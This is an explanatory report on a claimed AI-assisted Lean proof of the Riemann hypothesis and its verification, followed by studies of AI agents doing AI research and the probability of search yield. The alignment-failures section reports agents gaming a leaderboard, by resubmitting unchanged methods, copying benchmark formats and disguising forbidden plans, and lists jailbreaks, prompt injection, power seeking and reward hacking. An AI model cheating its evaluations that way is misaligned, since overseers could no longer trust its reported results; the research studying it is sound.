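On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic put a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his website, while OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript was still unpublished. He released the proof only as Lean code, so anyone could download it and check it by computer, but nobody could read it like an ordinary paper.

### How far the primes can stray

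Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number n, roughly one whole number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a trillion it is about one in 28. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any limit. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion and misses the true count by only about 38,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the error eventually becomes a negligible share of the total. The Riemann hypothesis implies a much tighter limit. For the primes up to x, once x is at least 2,657, the error must be smaller than

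(√x ln x)/(8π).

For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

For s = 2, the sum is about 1.645. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime. The function therefore contains information about the primes. Riemann let s be a complex number and extended the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2 (Quanta Magazine, *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes*, 2022), which would put them all on one vertical line in the complex plane.

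Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part b, its wave grows in height roughly like x^b. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million and x^(3/4) is a billion. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so any zero to its left has a partner equally far to its right. A single zero off the line would therefore break the limit for some large x.

In 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*). But there are infinitely many zeros, and nobody had reduced the hypothesis to a finite list of cases that a computer could check.

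Few people expected a proof soon. In August 2026 Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally increased the proportion of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the critical line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. According to Understanding AI, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

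### A four-page note and 175,187 files

Alpöge released a four-page note and 14 archives of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archives counted 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments.

In the note, Alpöge said that a written version would be unreadable "slop" and that his own attempt had passed 250,000 pages. Many news outlets repeated this figure as the length of the proof. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, and he later apologised for it. He also conceded that the Lean code contained much obvious junk, but pointed out that it compiled.

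### Stepanov's method and the chain of theta lifts

The note only outlines the argument. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations in finite number systems. For example, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 should have about p solutions when arithmetic wraps around after a prime p. The finite version of the hypothesis limits the difference between the actual number and p to 2√p, so for p = 101 there must be between 81 and 121 solutions.

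Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. The polynomial (x − 1)³, for example, has a triple zero at 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, and the nearest counterpart is repeated divisibility. For example, 72 can be divided by 2 three times before reaching an odd number, so 2 is in a sense a triple factor of 72. Repeated divisibility also limits how small a nonzero number can be, because a whole number that can be halved twenty times is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the proof in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy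 zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's central ideas is a conflict of this kind, between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be.

The proof uses a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions studied in number theory, and a theta lift turns a form with one group of symmetries into a form with another. Bounding a sum over the primes up to X takes a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million.

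Alpöge's note includes a timeline, which he says Claude compiled. It runs from the "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH" (the generalised Riemann hypothesis) on 16 November. Entries in between concern theta lifts and divisibility, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Mint reports that he dated the discovery to late on 15 November, when he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to go public, and the note appeared the day after trading began. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation. The number theorist Andrew Granville thought a fall in the share price could explain the timing, and said Alpöge should have prepared a clearer account first (UA.News' *Anthropic mathematician claims AI-assisted Riemann hypothesis proof*).

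### What Alpöge credits to Claude

Alpöge writes that he had been planning for this problem since he was a student and that he steered the work towards the right setting. He credits Claude with crucial later steps and says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". In particular, Claude suggested making the chain about √X lifts long.

Reports based on the note disagree about who thought of using a chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude only with its length, while Maier and Freedom Bunker credit Claude with both. This matters for judging what Claude contributed, because replacing repeated zeros with theta lifts is the step that connects Stepanov's method to another field. Choosing the length may have been just as decisive, but it depends on that connection.

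Alpöge also admits that he has not mastered parts of the argument, especially those involving higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his description of what Claude had worked out from a machine-written summary, and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". The account of who did what therefore comes from a participant who works for the company that makes Claude and who did not fully understand Claude's part. A Lean check cannot show who had which idea. A record of their six weeks of exchanges would be better evidence.

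If the account is accurate, Alpöge, a number theorist, chose the approach himself and contributed more mathematics to this proof than OpenAI's staff did to the Navier–Stokes proof. The announcement did not name the version of Claude he used, and later reports call it only "internal" or "unreleased", so outsiders have little basis for estimating the cost.

### The four criteria for trusting the Lean proof

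Eight days before the release, Xena published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof. The formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, the theorem in the code must match the statement, and the proof must be valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof against each criterion.

Settling the statement was easy because Alpöge used the existing definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this formal statement more than a year earlier, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a function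 in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a meaningless value there. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem had no comparable definition, and the theorem's first version was too weak.

Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and all got the same export file, which records the complete proof in a raw form other programs can check. Maier adds that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the library's definition of the zeta function.

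To test the match, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

Several kernels checked the exported proof. They included nanoda, which is written in Rust, and con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those guarantees assume that set theory is sound. They are useful because kernels that implement the same logic would all miss a flaw in that logic. The checkers worked only from the export file, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not affect them. This guards against attacks like the one made possible by the kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in July. Volunteers found no "sorry" in the code and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

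The communities announced their "full confidence" on 21 November, before every check had finished. They listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that its run over the full file had not produced a result by the morning of 22 November. By then, Lean's own checker had accepted every module separately. The official Comparator run on the main proof was also unfinished, and Kevin Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. No check had rejected the proof, and Root.cz reported on 1 December that nobody had documented an error that would refute it.

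Volunteers also used the theorem to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n. According to the inequality, every n above 5,040 satisfies

σ(n) < 1.7811 n ln(ln n),

where 1.7811 is a rounded constant. For n = 5,040, the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the right side, which is about 19,237. For n = 10,080, they add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,877. This derivation passed a full Comparator run. Rothgang's advice was to test a formal statement by proving something interesting about it, and here the result is a claim about ordinary arithmetic that does not mention the zeta function.

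Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". The only plausible remaining doubts are that all the checkers share a fault or that experts have missed an error in Mathlib's definitions for more than a year.

### Which generalised versions the proof covers

The communities certified only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's files also contain four theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, and Maier reports that these too match Mathlib's statements. A Dirichlet L-function is a variant of the zeta function that follows primes with a particular remainder. One example is

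1/1ˢ − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which mathematicians use to compare primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis for these functions, and a proof removes that assumption.

Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for broader families of functions, which the files do not cover. Alpöge wrote that he expected to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis "with more time". On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to the Dedekind zeta functions of two kinds of number system, totally real fields and CM fields. These functions play the same role for algebraic number fields as the Riemann zeta function does for whole numbers. A day later an independent check confirmed that Axiom's code compiles. But the code takes three published theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that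 their formal versions match the originals.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the original proof turned out to be a poor measure of the difficulty of the mathematics. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, a reduction of 99.6%. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Root.cz reports that the shorter proof keeps all five main theorems and has passed independent checks.

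Other people have tried to turn the code back into ordinary mathematics. The rh-lean-roadmap project published a 1,687-page explanation, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155 pages. Both relied heavily on AI, and no independent reviewer has read either in full. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had expected that the community could get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

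Rubinstein's draft is the most useful evidence so far on whether the proof contains a new idea. In March, Tao explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's account reveals a surprising connection between the primes, theta functions and elliptic curves with extra symmetries, which would be the second of Tao's possibilities. Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, so the originality seems to lie in combining existing tools, as it did for the unit distance conjecture.

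However, the combination was much harder to dismiss as something people had overlooked. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that generations of leading mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis, and that many other experts spent little time on it because they saw no clear path to a solution. Witten's explanation of the Yang–Mills proof, that too few people had worked on a known route, does not fit the Riemann hypothesis because nobody knew a route to a proof.

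Specialists have no settled view yet. The Lean and Mathlib communities referred to "the new ideas in this proof", but their expertise lay in checking it. Soon after the release, Understanding AI wrote that the proof was too long and rough to tell whether its ideas would be useful in other areas. Axiom's extension, if it holds up, suggests that they are useful for at least closely related problems. The mathematician Hector Pasten had hoped for more, telling Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

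James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but noted that nobody fully understood the proof as of early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A rival proof and the Clay prize

Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November. The Lean community had certified Alpöge's far longer proof in a day. If Masullo's proof is correct, a person proved the hypothesis before Claude did, and the problem was not beyond human reach. But several months of private reading are weaker evidence than a Lean check, and claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis have almost always failed.

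The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize for the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one "of historic significance", but warned that reaching a real understanding of the proof would be "long and difficult" (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean certificate does not replace the publication and two-year wait that Clay requires. The institute's rules allow several people to share a prize but do not mention AI (Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*). Bridson told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing (The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, early December).

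## AI agents on research with weaker checks

Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, but most research has no comparable check. AI research allows a comparison because a program can score only some of its tasks. A program can time code or mark a model's answers to a test, but no program can reliably decide whether a paper about language models is worth publishing. In 2026, researchers tested AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, on both kinds of task. The agents did much better on the tasks that a program could score, though those tasks were also shorter and easier to repeat.

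### Faster training code and a weak supervisor

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

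Anthropic points out that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that the company can now train its own models 52 times faster. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up on the same code is more informative. The task was well suited to generate-and-verify search, because Claude could rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again, and a failed attempt did little harm.

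In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the less routine problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The weak model's performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 75% would recover three quarters of the gap. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

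### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
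| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | states what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information improperly |
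| Reward hacking | satisfies a measure of the goal instead of the goal itself |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and trained that model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents were not allowed to train the small model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

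The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark, the program calculated

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has therefore closed half of the gap. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

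To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers used an additional benchmark for each failure that the agents could not see. The method at the top of the leaderboard improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which an AI system talks to the model and tries to provoke such behaviour.

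These precautions were necessary. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their method did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

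The version of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The evidence supports the narrower claim about "well-characterized" failures, because the agents could work only on failures that someone had already built a test for. This is an important limit on plans to automate alignment research.

### Ideas from 28 human researchers

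Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for reducing seven of the ten failures. All 28 people had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented and scored it in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

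Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, so their earliest attempts were usually no better. People supplied only about four ideas per failure, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods all truly closed 30% of the gap, and each measurement were typically off by 3 percentage points, the highest score would usually be about 38%. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

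They conclude that the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find many promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

Starting with a human idea did not help the agents much, either. The 30 runs in which the researchers supplied one did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same literature, though, so all the agents were already building on human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a technique published in 2023.

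Chen and colleagues then required the agents to use more original methods, with a language model judging novelty. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, above the 36 for human ideas. Its benchmark performance did not get worse, but it did worse in the Petri conversations. A similar experiment on power seeking produced a method that did much better in those conversations. So the agents could produce ideas that at least another model considered unusual, but they rarely did so unless required to.

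### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a scorer. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge the agents' work in detail.

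One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that one could measure and control by changing the model's internal numbers, or weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model may become less accurate on new data, for example when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients. The alarm should go off only if accuracy falls, and it has to work before anyone knows the correct answers.

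For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments, and full web access. People fixed a software fault, extended the original deadline by a day, and asked for a clearer final draft, but gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They rented and repaired computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 colleagues of the researchers who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

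But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. In the personality paper, the agent had studied five traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, without a good reason for choosing them. It trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make its control of the trait look stronger than it was. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

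The other agent tried to build its alarm from signals inside the model. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending the claim that such signals offer no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals does not show that all will fail. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen thought this repeated earlier work. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

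Two cases cannot show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worthwhile. Most importantly for a comparison with people, no human researcher tried either question under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and other records so that outsiders can check their conclusions, but they have withheld some material on the paper that is still unpublished.

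Other AI-written papers have passed human review. In 2025 the system AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only those that reviewers accept. Reviewers are also inconsistent. Researchers estimated that a second round of review would reject about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, based on experiments in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. Still, the workshop paper is a reason not to treat two rejections as proof that agents cannot do unscored research.

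| Task | What judged the result | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | timer and correctness checks | about 52 times faster | 4 times faster in four to eight hours |
| Train with a weak supervisor | fixed performance scale | 97% of the gap | 23% of the gap |
| Reduce deception | benchmarks | 85% of the gap | 20% of the gap, without revision |
| Control personality traits | an author of the original paper | 2 out of 6 | no attempt under the same limits |
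| Detect loss of accuracy | an author of the original paper | 1 out of 6 | no attempt under the same limits |

### What else could explain the difference

The missing scorer is an obvious explanation for the two rejections, but the standard of success was also very different. Chen's agents only had to raise a score and could use familiar techniques, while Kirgis's agents had to produce something new enough to publish. A conference reviewer might have rejected many of the sycophancy methods as well. A weaker model cannot be the reason, at least in the comparison with the ten alignment failures, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8.

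The length of a project also matters. The original papers took months of work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. But a long project can be hard even with enough time. The agents gradually stopped following their instructions, including the rules on exploration and the limits on length, as one would expect if they had trouble keeping track of a project over several days. Chen's agents avoided much of this difficulty because they started a new session for every attempt, with a file of notes and a leaderboard showing what had worked. The scorer helped turn a two-day project into many short ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of having no scorer.

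Kirgis's agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, but the main reviewer accepted none in fifteen rounds. It identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they needed a different approach. AlphaEvolve also tends to do poorly without a score that rises as its answers improve, and repeated rejections give little indication of whether a draft is getting better. It is also unclear how good these AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

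Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly by asking Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement appears to be improving, but the test does not show that it is better than a researcher's.

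The software around the agents may have held them back too. A fault erased working memory 14 times for the agent studying the alarm and five times for the other agent. To check whether this mattered, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own software. The new agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it again ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea on a larger scale. A bigger budget might have helped, though the reviewers of the first two papers complained more about the choice of experiments than their number. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

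Even a perfect scorer is of limited use if each score takes a long time. At half an hour per experiment, one processor can run 336 experiments in a week. At three days per experiment, it can finish only two. Chen and colleagues expect this delay to become a problem when studying failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment research could then advance more slowly than research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a different problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Some tasks are hard to judge at any speed, and convincing results on them may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

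### The overall pace of research at Anthropic

If agents sped up every part of AI research as much as they speed up training code, the whole field would be moving much faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of development in its internal measures that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic also considers the model "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

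This may seem to conflict with the company's other figures. In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and more code does not necessarily mean better models.

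A large speed-up in one part of a project can also have a modest effect on the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that coding takes half the time of a research project, and agents make it 52 times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the project takes

1/2 + (1/2)/52 ≈ 0.51

of its original time, so it is still slightly less than twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The supply of computing power also limits how many experiments it can run. The absence of a doubling therefore does not show that agents lack good ideas, because slow experiments and human review could hold back a research team with excellent ones.

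The measure also comes from the company that makes the model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests used to assess that earlier model had become too easy to be informative, leaving Anthropic to rely on impressions. Opus 5.5 had some testing from outside the company. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its five tasks included a contest in training a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR worked without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary. Anthropic says the outside findings were consistent with its own.

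Researchers also disagree about how much the unscored work matters. Anthropic argues that important new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up the field without writing a paper that Africa or Nguyen would accept. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

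## How yield grows with compute

A company that wants more discoveries can pay for more attempts, use a better model or search more efficiently. Each option has a different effect on yield, which is the number or quality of accepted discoveries for a given amount of compute, and basic probability explains much of the difference.

### The chance that one of many runs succeeds

If each independent run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

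1 − (1 − p)^k.

FunSearch found its 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs, a success rate of about 2.9% per run. At that rate, 24 runs give an even chance of success, 80 give a 90% chance and 159 give a 99% chance. Because there were only four successes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 7%, so a 90% chance might take only 30 runs or as many as 300.

If each run has a small chance p of success, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p runs. Doubling p halves that number, and a good hint from people can save dozens of runs. X-evolve, which had a hint, succeeded in three of five runs, and at that rate three runs would be enough for a 90% chance.

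If a problem needs an idea that the system cannot produce, the chance of success per run, p, is zero and more runs don't help. Failures alone cannot prove that p is zero. GPT-6 Astra failed about three times on each of 56 problems in Epoch AI's Erdős test, but even a system that succeeds on 63% of runs would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. It would take about 300 straight failures on one problem to be 95% confident that p is below 1%. Astra's chances must have been low on most of the 56, but three attempts are too few to distinguish a problem it would solve once in 50 runs from one it would never solve.

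Early success rates can also be misleading when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a list has 50 easy problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved per attempt, and 50 hard ones, each with a 0.1% chance. Ten attempts at each problem solve nearly all the easy ones and probably none of the hard ones. Another 90 attempts at each hard problem, or 4,500 in total, solve about four more.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

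The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Suppose instead that a checker passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones, and that 1 candidate in 1,000 is good. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes one good one and about ten bad ones, so about 9% of what passes is good. Out of a million, it passes about 1,000 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones, and the share is still about 9%.

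A checker that passed only 1 bad candidate in 10,000 would raise the share to about 91%. Adding a second check as good as the first would do the same, provided that the two make unrelated mistakes. A generator that got 1 candidate in 10 right would do about as well with the original checker. Aletheia's own check left experts with a mixture like the one in the example. Of the 200 answers they could grade, only 13 correctly answered the intended question.

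Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on another. They then took the programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them on a much larger hidden set. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the hidden ones.

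Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. For some of them, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. No amount of resampling could close that gap, because more attempts produce more passing programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

The researchers also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting a program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. At lower ratios, some of the models benefited from many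 more attempts. All four models dated from 2024 or earlier.

Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which they treat as never accepting a wrong proof. With Lean, extra attempts therefore help whenever p is above zero. But this holds only if the formal statement matches the real problem. If it is accidentally easier, more attempts mainly raise the chance that the system proves the easier version.

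### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

The simplest alternative to evolutionary program search is independent sampling, which generates each program from the task description alone and keeps the best. Researchers usually compare the two methods at an equal number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this comparison gives evolutionary search far more compute.

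The researchers analysed 600 runs by three evolutionary methods on five tasks. OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve, EvoX also evolves its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve adjusts its search to recent progress. Three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and ordering transactions so that they finish sooner. The other two were packing circles in a square and the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Each method had 40 runs of 200 proposals on each task, all with GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they also drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

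An independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, while a proposal used 16,000 to 39,000, about six times as many on average. Proposals use more because their prompts include the program to be edited and some earlier ones, and these programs grow longer during the run. Some methods also make extra calls to the model to plan the search. Token use also varied between the evolutionary methods, by a factor of up to 1.9 on the same task.

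The researchers then gave both sides equal numbers of tokens, so that sampling got about six times as many attempts.

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Evolution's lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% |

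Each range covers the three methods after the researchers removed programs that had cheated. At equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by more than 5% on the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, where repeatedly editing a good program kept improving the results.

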